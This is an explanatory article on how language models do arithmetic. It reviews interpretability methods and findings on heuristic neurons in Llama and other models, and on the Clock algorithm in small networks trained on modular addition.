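# Heuristics or algorithms: how language models do arithmetic, and whether it is table lookup or thinking

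## How researchers find out what a language model computes

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given "226 − 68 =", a good one continues with 158. It learned to do this during training, without anyone programming in a subtraction routine, and whatever does the subtracting is somewhere among its billions of numerical weights. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, from those weights and the activity they produce, how a network gets from input to output. Simple arithmetic has become one of the field's standard test cases because the right answer is always known and people know several quite different ways to reach it.

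Researchers disagree about whether language models do arithmetic with heuristics or with an algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found neurons that each apply a narrow memorized rule, and called the collection a "bag of heuristics". Other groups found a compact procedure, the Clock algorithm, that turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. The dispute mostly concerns answers given in a single pass through the network's layers, which produces one piece of text with no written working.

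### Three ways to reach 158

A machine could subtract using a lookup table, which stores the answer for every possible input so that the machine can read it without calculating. For two numbers between 0 and 999, the table needs a million entries, or about half that if it leaves out negative results. Each entry is independent, so corrupting the one for 226 − 68 would not affect the one for 226 − 69.

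A model could also combine heuristics, rules that each cover some inputs and narrow down the answer without settling it. For 226 − 68, one rule might add weight to answers from 150 to 180 because the two numbers are about that far apart, and another to answers ending in 8 because the last digits are 6 and 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both rules. A third rule could use remainders after division by 3. The remainder is 1 for 226 and 2 for 68, so it must be 2 for the difference, which leaves only 158. The rules can apply in any order, since each only adds weight to the answers that fit it. A bag of heuristics is a large collection of such rules whose separate contributions add up to the answer.

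The machine could instead compute 226 − 68 by the school method. Since 6 is less than 8, it borrows from the tens column and computes 16 − 8 = 8. The tens column now holds 1, which is less than 6, so it borrows from the hundreds column and computes 11 − 6 = 5. One hundred remains, so the answer is 158. This method is an algorithm, a procedure that reaches the answer through intermediate results (here the digits and the borrows) and works the same way for every input in its domain. It therefore needs no new rule for 5,226 − 68.

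The borders between lookup tables, heuristics and algorithms are not sharp. A child doing column subtraction has usually memorized that 16 − 8 is 8, so the algorithm contains a small table, and a large enough set of heuristics could cover every sum that a table covers. The difference still matters to the question of whether a machine thinks. Looking up an answer in a table involves no calculation, so any intelligence the answer reflects went into filling the table. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a conversational machine built on that principle to argue that intelligent behaviour alone does not make a thing intelligent. An algorithm has steps that one can compare with a person's working, but it is much less obvious where a collection of heuristics belongs.

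A model's wrong answers give some evidence of how it does arithmetic. A lookup table should fail wherever an entry is missing, a collection of heuristics should fail on groups of sums where few rules apply or the rules conflict, and a faulty algorithm should fail whenever a sum requires the faulty step. But any test covers a finite set of sums, and many mechanisms would produce the same answers on that set, so the answers alone can't establish which one the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box and examines pairs of inputs and outputs, from mechanistic study, which examines the internal computation that connects them.

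### From tokens to logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary. Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Meta's Llama 3 models have a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) chose them for this reason in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, a study of arithmetic neurons. These models read "226 − 68 =" as four tokens and must produce 158 in a single pass. The original LLaMA has one token per digit, so it produces the 1, the 5 and the 8 in separate passes and can use the earlier digits to compute the later ones. Single-token numbers make the calculation easier to study because all of it has to finish at one position, the "=" sign.

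Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and runs the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters). Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which add their outputs to the vector without overwriting it. After any layer, the vector is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added, so it makes sense to ask how much one part contributed to 158.

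Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the "=" sign can copy information from the position that holds 226. An MLP layer processes each position separately, using thousands of neurons (about 14,000 per layer in Llama-3-8B). This limits how a model can do arithmetic, because 226 and 68 enter the network at different positions and no MLP layer can combine them until attention has brought them together.

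After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the model answers 158 if that token has the highest logit.

### Neurons as keys and values

The output of an MLP layer is a sum with one term for each neuron. Leaving out constants:

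output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, and kᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i. The product x · kᵢ is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. f is a simple nonlinear function (a common choice turns negative numbers into zero), and its result aᵢ is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its fixed vector vᵢ by aᵢ and adds the result to the layer's output. Llama 3 computes the activation with an extra set of weights that acts as a gate, but the output is still a sum of this form.

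Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading kᵢ in the formula as a key, which matches some pattern in the input, and vᵢ as a value, which the neuron writes out when the pattern appears. They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled 160 of its 65,536 neurons, and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one pattern in every neuron's fragments, such as text that ends in a time range or text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the token that a value vector promoted most matched the word that followed the neuron's top fragment up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In the lower ten layers, the match rate was close to zero.

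In arithmetic, a neuron's key might match subtraction problems whose answer is between 150 and 180, and its value might raise the logits of the tokens for those numbers. A neuron that fires for a recognizable numerical pattern and raises the logits of answers that fit it is called a heuristic neuron.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" uses the word "memories" for layers that add up the outputs of many neurons, whereas a lookup table returns one entry. In the network that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated hundreds of neurons in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every single neuron in it.

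Barez and colleagues point out that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a label such as "fires for differences from 150 to 180" may describe what a neuron does on arithmetic problems but not what it does on other inputs.

### Changing the activity inside

A neuron that is active on subtraction prompts may still have no effect on the answer, so researchers test for an effect by changing the activity inside the model. In activation patching, they replace one part's activity with its activity on another prompt and see whether the answer changes. For example, they run the model on "21 + 17 =" and save the activity of one MLP layer at the final position. They then run the model on "226 − 68 =", replacing that layer's activity at the final position with the saved activity. If the output shifts from 158 towards 38, the layer carries information that helps determine which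 of the two answers the model gives.

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, put a number on the swing, and later arithmetic studies have kept it. With P for probabilities before the patch and P* for those after it, the score for this example is

effect = ½ [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

If the patch raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 5% and lowers that of 158 from 80% to 40%, the two terms are 4 and 1, and the effect is their average, 2.5. Because the changes are relative, a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand counts for far more than either. To guard against this sort of distortion, Stolfo and colleagues repeated their analysis with differences in log probability and reached the same conclusions.

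Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the method traces only the difference between the two prompts, so the results depend on the choice of second prompt. If the first prompt is "226 − 68 =", patching from "226 + 68 =" identifies the parts of the model that handle the operator, while patching from "231 − 68 =" identifies those sensitive to the first number. Neither experiment will reveal a part that only detects that the prompt is an arithmetic problem, even if that part is essential.

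What a pasting experiment tests depends on its direction. Researchers can test whether a part is necessary for the answer by pasting activity from another run into a successful one. To test whether the part is sufficient to restore the answer, they paste good activity into a failing run. These tests can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two parts feeding a third. If the third requires both, breaking either one spoils the result, but repairing only one doesn't restore it. If it requires only one, repairing either restores the result and breaking either does no harm. Real networks contain this kind of redundancy. When researchers disable some attention heads, backup heads compensate for much of the loss, so the original heads look less important than they were. Overlapping rules for 158 could be underestimated in the same way.

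Most studies patch one part at a time and then infer how the parts work together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, question that inference. If patching one head moves a logit by 0.5, single patches generally cannot show whether it would still do so after an earlier head had changed. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the interaction they looked for was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when they patched two parts at once. The error from ignoring such interactions may be small in practice. On one well-studied circuit, which picks the right name to complete a sentence, changing an earlier head shifted a later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. That result doesn't establish the same for arithmetic, where claims about independent rules depend on the contributions being independent.

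Ablation is a blunt method that switches off part of a network by setting it to zero, or fixes it at its average value, to see what the network can no longer do. An experimenter might hold one neuron at its average over many sums and check whether the model still completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. The average is usually a better choice than zero, which has no special meaning for a neuron and may push the network into a state it never normally enters.

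Ablation in bulk gives the standard test of a circuit, which is the subset of a network's parts that carries out a given task. The experimenter fixes everything outside the proposed circuit at its average and measures what survives. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that the circuit keeps:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

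If the full model scores 1.0 on "226 − 68 =" and similar sums, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit 0.9, faithfulness is (0.9 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0.2), or about 0.88. Nikankin and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues both calculate the score by dividing the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit of any token. A circuit can therefore score well and still get the answer wrong. For example, if 158 gets a logit of 19 and 159 gets 20, the score is 0.95, but the top answer is 159, which is incorrect. High faithfulness on this measure is good evidence that the circuit strongly promotes the right token, but weaker evidence that it gets the sum right.

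The result of an ablation experiment also depends on which parts of the model are left intact. When Naganna and colleagues tested their set of arithmetic neurons, they ablated other MLP neurons only from layer 16 upwards and left attention and the earlier layers intact, so their result concerns the last stage of the calculation. Barez and colleagues say that circuits usually explain 60–80% of the behaviour being studied, and that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

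### Reading the activity inside

Other tools examine the network's internal state without changing it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the vector at one layer. For example, a probe can test whether the number 158 is already recoverable at the "=" sign after layer 10. Naganna and colleagues trained and tested such probes using about 9,400 sums that Llama-3-8B answers correctly, holding back a fifth for testing. There were about 990 possible answers, so guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. The probes passed 50% accuracy at layer 19 and peaked at 92% at layer 29, which shows that processing in the later layers makes the answer easy to recover.

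A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that researchers train the probe after the model and on a different task, so the probe's success shows a correlation between the vector and the property but not what the later layers do with it. For example, a probe might recover from the vector for 226 that the number is even, although no later part of the network uses that fact. Probes can recover a good deal of information even from networks with random weights.

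In arithmetic, a probe can produce an answer that the model hasn't computed. If a vector encodes 226 and 68 separately, a powerful enough probe can learn to subtract them and get 158. Using a linear probe reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a difference is a linear function of the two numbers. One check is to train the same probe on shuffled labels, which it can match only by memorizing, and compare its accuracy with that on the real labels.

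A stronger check is to remove the information the probe found and see whether the output changes. The experimenter finds the direction in the vector that separates even numbers from odd ones, removes the vector's component along it, and runs the rest of the network. If "226 − 68 =" now produces odd answers as often as even ones, the network was relying on that information. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive, because the network may contain a second copy of the information elsewhere.

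The logit lens, which needs no training, multiplies the vector from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the network had stopped there. Applied at every layer to "226 − 68 =", it might show a scatter of tokens early on, then numbers in roughly the right range, then 158. Much of the evidence about heuristic neurons comes from applying the lens to a single neuron's output vector to see which numbers the neuron promotes. The method assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one. Geva and colleagues suggested that a difference in format might explain why it gave such unreadable results for the lower layers of their model. Like a probe, the lens shows what information researchers can recover from a vector, but they need patching or ablation to show that the network depends on that information.

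### Where the arithmetic happens

Stolfo and colleagues were among the first to use these tools to study arithmetic in language models. They mainly studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They asked it questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", using six wordings for each of the four basic operations and mostly numbers up to 300, which GPT-J reads as single tokens. Then they patched the activations of each attention block and MLP layer, at each position, from one question into another with different numbers.

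Most parts made little difference. The first MLP layer mattered at the positions of the two numbers, as expected, since those are the tokens that changed. At the final position, attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20 stood out.

The first experiment could not show whether a part of the model mattered because it carried the two numbers or because it carried their result. So Stolfo and colleagues ran it again with pairs of questions that share an answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching still swapped the numbers but no longer changed the result. The attention layers behaved much as before, but the later MLP layers at the final position went from 40.2% of the total effect of all MLP layers to 4.4%. Their share also fell in Pythia 2.8B (from 43.2% to 5.8%), in LLaMA 7B (from 36.1% to 7.5%) and in a version of LLaMA fine-tuned for arithmetic. This suggests that attention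 carries the numbers to the last position and the later MLP layers produce the answer there.

Two comparisons suggest that this route handles calculation and not number words in general. The later MLP layers accounted for 8.7% of the effect when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt ("How many apples does Paul have?"), and 4.2% when it answered factual questions, such as matching a capital to its country. Training can also create the route. Pythia 2.8B showed little sign of it on sums with three numbers. After Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on such sums, it answered about 40% correctly and its late MLP layers became active.

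The researchers mostly patched each MLP layer as a single block. In layer 19 they also examined individual neurons, and found that half of the 400 most influential ones were the same whether the question used numerals or number words, compared with about 10% by chance. But they did not investigate what pattern each neuron responds to. A table, a bag of heuristics or the Clock algorithm could each occupy the layers around layer 20 and give the same patching results, so telling them apart requires examining the individual neurons in those layers.

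## The case for a bag of heuristics in language models

Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons in the later MLP layers of four models with no extra training in arithmetic: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt had four tokens, as in "226 − 68 =". Both numbers were between 0 and 300, and the answer had to fit in a single token. The operators were addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division, which drops the remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11.

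Llama3-8B answered 95% of the problems correctly, with multiplication its weakest operation at 84%. Pythia-6.9B answered 43% correctly and GPT-J 37%. Division, where half the problems have the answer 0, raised both scores considerably. Pythia got only 4% of subtractions right. Most of the experiments used only problems that the model had answered correctly, so they mainly describe how a model reaches correct answers. The detailed evidence comes from Llama3-8B, though the main experiments gave similar results in the other three models.

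### The route to 158

To find the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues patched each attention head and MLP layer at each position, using 100 problems per operator. The circuit contains all the MLP layers but only six of the model's 1,024 attention heads for addition, subtraction or division, and twenty for multiplication.

The model first processes 226 and 68 separately, with the first MLP layer adding numerical detail to each token's vector. One neuron in this layer fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another fires for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy information to the position of the equals sign. A head in layer 2 copies the operator, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 16 copies the first. To check that each head carries information about only one token, the researchers stopped earlier heads from moving anything into the position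 it reads from. The circuit performed as well as before.

The MLP layers perform the rest of the computation at the final position. Linear probes could recover the answer accurately only at that position, and only from layer 16 onwards. The whole circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, with a low of 0.90 for multiplication.

Nikankin and colleagues then patched the neurons in these later layers one at a time. A few had large effects and most had almost none. When they kept the 200 most influential neurons in each layer (about 1.5%) and fixed the rest at their average activations, faithfulness stayed high. That is 3,200 neurons for each operator across 16 layers.

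The important neurons differ between operators. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of them are unique to each operator, and so treated the four operators as having separate circuits at the level of neurons. That figure may overstate the separation. They also report that when the lists of important neurons for two operators are combined, an average of 54% of the neurons are on both lists. Since the lists are equally long, about 70% of one operator's neurons would also be on the other's list.

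### What the neurons respond to

To see what a neuron does, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Many grids showed a recognizable pattern. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for example, is highly active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180. According to the logit lens, its output vector raises the logits of the tokens for those same numbers, so on "226 − 68 =" the neuron helps raise the logit of 158.

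The researchers sorted the patterns they saw into five types:

| Type | The neuron fires when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | one of the numbers, or the result, lies in an interval | subtraction results from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | one of the numbers, or the result, leaves a given remainder | subtraction results divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | one of the numbers, or the result, fits a three-digit template | sums with 6 in the tens place |
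| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | a number minus itself, which promotes 0 |
| Multi-result | the result is one of two to four unrelated values (division only) | quotients of 4, 5 or 7 |

Nikankin and colleagues also distinguished direct heuristics from indirect ones. A direct heuristic depends on both numbers and promotes plausible answers, as neuron 12439 does. An indirect heuristic depends on only one number and often does not promote plausible answers. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responds to small numbers in addition problems, but the tokens it promotes most include 922, 169 and 322. The researchers think such neurons supply information for later layers to use.

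A program matched thousands of neurons to heuristics. For example, the rule "the result is between 150 and 180" covers 4,216 subtraction problems with operands from 0 to 300. The program finds the 4,216 problems on which a neuron is most active and counts how many fit the rule. If the share is at least 0.6, the neuron gets that label. For direct heuristics, the program first multiplies the neuron's activation by the logit that its output vector gives to the correct answer, so a neuron only scores well if it also promotes the right tokens. A neuron can get several labels. Of the top 3,200 neurons for each operator, 91% matched at least one heuristic.

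The 91% figure is less impressive if neurons can easily match a rule by chance, and there are many rules to match. The modulo type alone allows 83 combinations of divisor and remainder, each of which can apply to the first number, the second number or the result. The threshold is also much stricter for some rules than for others. Only about 9% of subtraction problems have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron unrelated to that rule would score about 0.09. But half of all problems have an even first number, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.5 on that rule and would need only a slight preference for even first numbers to pass. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of what each neuron does, and chose the 0.6 threshold by manually estimating how many false and missed matches different thresholds produced.

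Even a label that fits well can be inexact. The "divisible by 8" neuron in the table most strongly promotes 192, 384, 288, 576, 336, 672, 96, 224, 608 and 768. All ten are also multiples of 16, and several are common in computing (768 is a standard screen height). The neuron may promote numbers that are common in text about computers, which "divisible by 8" describes only roughly.

Other researchers have confirmed some of the types better than others. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used a different method on a related model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave it all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution to the output tracked some property of the sum. For every last digit, they found at least one neuron that separated sums ending in that digit from other sums at least 90% of the time.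 They also found neurons for the tens digit, but these were noisier and may instead track the approximate size of the sum.

For remainders, Arora and colleagues tested every divisor from 2 to 9 and found almost nothing except one neuron for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5. For 3, 7 and 9, no neuron did much better than chance. Nikankin and colleagues had kept divisors such as 7 and 13 on their list but dropped 12 and 14, which no neuron matched. The studies used different ranges of numbers and different measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but labels for unusual remainders look less reliable than labels for digits. The divisors that did turn up, 2, 5 and 10, also matter most in the rival account based on Fourier features.

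### Switching heuristics off

Nikankin and colleagues used two ablation experiments to test whether the model relies on the neurons in the way their labels suggest.

In one experiment, the researchers switched off all the neurons labeled with a given heuristic by setting their activations to zero. For the heuristic "the first number is even", they tested the model on 100 problems that fit it, such as 226 − 68, and 100 that didn't, all of which the model normally got right. Averaged over the heuristics, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the problems that fit, and by less on those that didn't.

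The model still solved about two-thirds of the problems after these neurons were removed, and Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. First, some neurons don't fire on every problem their label covers, so removing them has no effect on the problems where they don't fire. Second, several kinds of heuristic contribute to each answer. If the model loses the neurons for results between 150 and 180, others can still favour 158 because of its last digit or because it is even.

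The other experiment therefore removed several heuristics at once. For each problem, the researchers listed every heuristic that should apply, given the two numbers and the correct answer, and switched off the neurons that best matched those heuristics. For comparison, they switched off the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when they switched off the relevant neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

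This shows that someone who knows only that the problem is 226 − 68 can use the labels to predict which neurons the model needs. But the test is easy to pass, because a neuron whose heuristic doesn't apply to a problem is usually close to inactive on it, and setting an inactive neuron to zero does very little. So the experiment mostly shows that neurons active on a problem matter more than inactive ones, which would also be true if the neurons were parts of an algorithm. It doesn't show that the neurons contribute independently, the assumption that Kadu and colleagues criticized in patching studies generally.

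### Steering the answer

Making a model give a particular wrong answer is harder than damaging it, because it requires knowing what the model's neurons contribute. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) attempted this with addition in Llama3-8B. They found 320 influential neurons in the later layers, about one in 700 of the neurons there. Zeroing them cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons had no measurable effect.

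They then tried to change single digits of the answer. To change the answer to 120 + 16 from 136 to 137, they zeroed the 50 neurons most closely linked to answers ending in 6, and set each of the 50 neurons most closely linked to answers ending in 7 to its average activation on sums that end in 7. Across all pairs of digits, such edits produced the chosen ones digit 81.4% of the time and the chosen tens digit 68.1% of the time. They produced the chosen hundreds digit only 39.0% of the time, even with 100 neurons. Steering towards the right digit also corrected 213 of the model's 388 errors in the ones place, although this requires knowing the right digit in advance.

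This is stronger evidence than ablation because it predicts which answer the model will give, and it supports the idea that particular neurons promote particular digits. The method works less well in other models and for subtraction. Success in the ones place fell to 49% in Llama3.2-3B and 42% in Llama3-70B. For subtraction in Llama3-8B, it was 61% with 150 neurons.

The failures have a pattern that a collection of unrelated rules would not predict. Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked 95.2% of the time and changing it to a 9 worked 93.4% of the time, but changing it to a 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. The digits behave as if arranged in a circle, with 9 next to 0. Du and colleagues suggest this is connected to the Fourier account, in which models represent numbers by positions on circles.

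Du and colleagues also tried the labelling method with the 0.6 threshold, and it recognized only 66 of their 320 neurons. This is not a failed replication of the 91%, because their list of rules was much shorter and covered only the digits of the result, but it does show that the percentage depends heavily on the list. They ranked neurons differently, by training a linear classifier to predict the digits of the answer from the activity of all 320. The classifier was over 90% accurate, so the neurons that the threshold rejected may still have carried information about the digits. That information may be spread across many neurons, none of which follows a rule that a person could name.

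### Wrong answers and early training

To see why the model fails on some problems, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. In the problems it got wrong, the correct token received less total support, even though these problems had more relevant heuristic neurons on average. For example, a neuron for even first numbers might fail to fire on 226, or it might fire but have an output vector that adds little support for 158.

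The difference in support was slight, and the sample was small. The result is also close to what one would expect under any theory, because if these neurons produce the answer at all, they should tend to support the correct token less on problems the model gets wrong. The negative finding is more informative because it rules out the simplest explanation of where a bag of heuristics should fail.

A model might first learn some other method and build heuristics on top of it later. Nikankin and colleagues looked for signs of this in Pythia-6.9B, because its developers published copies saved at many points during training. They examined copies from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000. The final model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually over this period. At each stage, the neurons that survived to the end accounted for an average of 79% of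 the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Switching off the relevant heuristic neurons badly damaged accuracy at every stage. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate algorithmic mechanism is unlikely.

Pythia-6.9B never became good at arithmetic, which weakens this argument. It finished training with 4% accuracy on subtraction, while Llama3-8B reaches 96%, so the two models may not have developed in the same way. The experiment also has the same problem as the ablations, because if the heuristic neurons were parts of an algorithm, they would be just as necessary at every stage of training.

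### Symbols, word problems and code

If neuron 12439 had only memorized pieces of text such as "226 − 68 =", it should not respond when the same subtraction appears in a story. To test how far arithmetic neurons depend on the form of a problem, Naganna and colleagues wrote the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems, always with the answer as the next token. Llama-3-8B solved 75% of multiplication problems in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words.

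For each of the three forms, the researchers ranked the later-layer neurons by their effect on the answer. The three lists overlapped most when each contained the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less as they grew longer. Once the lists reached about 100 to 500 neurons per layer, the neurons common to all three were enough for nearly full performance on addition and subtraction, as long as attention and the earlier layers stayed intact. Removing these shared neurons badly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

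Naganna and colleagues then looked at calculations that the model got right in one form and wrong in another, such as a problem it solved in code but not in symbols. They saved the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run and pasted them into the failing one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. It repaired 80–85% in multiplication and about 90% in division when the successful run was a word problem, but the division results were less consistent when the successful run was code. Pasting activations from the same number of random neurons repaired almost nothing.

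They conclude that the model uses the same circuit in every form and that failures come from the circuit being in the wrong state. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. By the later layers, the activations from the successful run already contain much information about the right answer, so pasting them into another run may just supply that answer. That would still be an important result, because it would show that the neurons represent answers the same way in all three forms, but it wouldn't show where the failing run went wrong. The mistake could have happened earlier, for example when attention heads gathered the numbers.

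The shared neurons also kept roughly the same roles. Naganna and colleagues labelled them separately in each form, with the same 0.6 threshold, and a neuron's sets of labels in two different forms overlapped by 0.75 on average (1 would mean identical sets). In all three forms, 30.6% of neurons had exactly the same labels. That is far above the 1–5% that came from shuffling the labels, but most neurons' labels still changed between forms. The method also left more neurons unlabelled than in the original study. It labelled 594 of the 784 shared neurons for addition and 424 of the 768 for division.

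These rules are narrow in the numbers they cover, but they are shared across different forms of a problem. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 contributes little or nothing to 226 + 68, which is 294, but it can respond to the same quantity in an equation, a program or a story, so it can't be a memory of one particular string of text. The heuristics therefore look more like parts of a general facility for calculation than fragments of remembered text, with the rest of the network translating each problem into a common format.

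*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that the model uses both for ordinary addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month comes six months after August. Zeroing those 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. In the study by Nikankin and colleagues, removing every neuron of one heuristic type lowered accuracy by only 29 points on average. Neurons with such a large effect on so many tasks are hard to describe as rules that each contribute a little to the answer.

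### Neither algorithms nor memorization

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". The evidence against plain memorization is good. The model can't have a neuron for each problem, because 3,200 neurons cover about 45,000 subtraction problems with numbers up to 300 and no negative answer. Most of the identified patterns span hundreds or thousands of problems. But the researchers still describe each heuristic as memorized, which leaves open whether a large enough collection of them amounts to a lookup table.

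The evidence against an algorithm is less direct. Llama3-8B makes mistakes, which a robust algorithm would not, but a network could also make mistakes by carrying out an algorithm imprecisely. The other evidence is that the heuristics combine in no particular order, though the study's own findings partly suggest otherwise. Neurons in the first layer detect properties of each number, attention heads bring the numbers together, indirect heuristics pass information on, and direct heuristics promote answers. This is at least a rough sequence with intermediate results, even if the last stage is a sum whose terms can come in any order.

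The same neurons might also be part of a more orderly process. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B, with each group controlling one digit of the answer. Many of the most informative neurons in each group looked like the heuristics in the table above. For example, a neuron for even results was in the ones-digit group, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds-digit group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be pieces of digit-by-digit circuits. They inspected the neurons by eye and call the result preliminary, but it shows that finding heuristics does not rule out a larger structure.

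The conclusion may also depend on how the models read numbers. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the methods people use require separate digits, and a model that reads 226 as one token doesn't receive them. Baeumel and colleagues examined Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes one digit at a time, as it produced the first digit of a three-digit answer. They found many neurons sensitive to the hundreds digits and none sensitive to the ones digits. Gemma's neurons might therefore look quite different from Llama3-8B's, even on the same problem.

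Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people recognize. Another description might fit the same neurons equally well, so theirs needs to be compared with alternatives. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes such a comparison for how models judge which of two quantities is larger. It derives several candidate explanations from the task itself, including the exact rule for comparing quantities, and measures how well each one predicts the model's behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues never scored their neurons as parts of an algorithm, so there is no equivalent figure to compare with the 91% for arithmetic.

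## The case for genuine algorithms in small trained networks

Neurons in a language model handle many tasks besides arithmetic, so it is hard to tell whether apparent heuristics are part of a more orderly procedure. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a small network on arithmetic alone and trying to work out everything it does. They usually choose modular addition, in which sums wrap round at a fixed number (the modulus), as hours do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

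Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, gave the first detailed account of how such a network adds. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. Each prompt consisted of two numbers and an equals sign, one token each, and the network had to produce the answer in a single pass. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 17 comes after 16. By the end of training, it got nearly every unseen sum right.

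### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had arranged the numbers round circles and was adding them as angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, later named this the Clock algorithm. It begins by representing each number a as a point on a circle, with two coordinates:

a → cos(wa), sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113

The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, counting up from 0 to 113 goes round the circle once, and with k = 5 it goes round five times. A number in this form is called a Fourier feature.

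The network then combines the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using the standard identities for the sum of two angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The wrapping needs no separate step, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score that depends on how close its point is to the point for a + b:

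cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The logit of c is a weighted sum of the scores for several frequencies.

The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, supplies the points for a and b. Attention and the MLP layer combine them, and the remaining weights compute the scores. Scoring is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, so fixed weights are enough. Combining the points is harder because the identities require multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Much of the later research concerns how networks perform that step.

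A modulus of 23 makes the numbers easier to follow. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 15.65° apart, which puts 17 at 266.1° and 9 at 140.9°. The identities give

cos(26w) = (−0.068)(−0.776) − (−0.998)(0.631) = 0.68

sin(26w) = (−0.998)(−0.776) + (−0.068)(0.631) = 0.73

These are the coordinates of the point for 3, which is at 47.0°, three steps of 15.65° from zero. So 3 gets a score of 1. The numbers 2 and 4 are each one step away from 3, so they score cos(15.65°), or 0.96, which is only 0.04 lower. With a modulus of 113, the gap would be about 0.0015, and the network would need very large weights to give the right answer a high probability.

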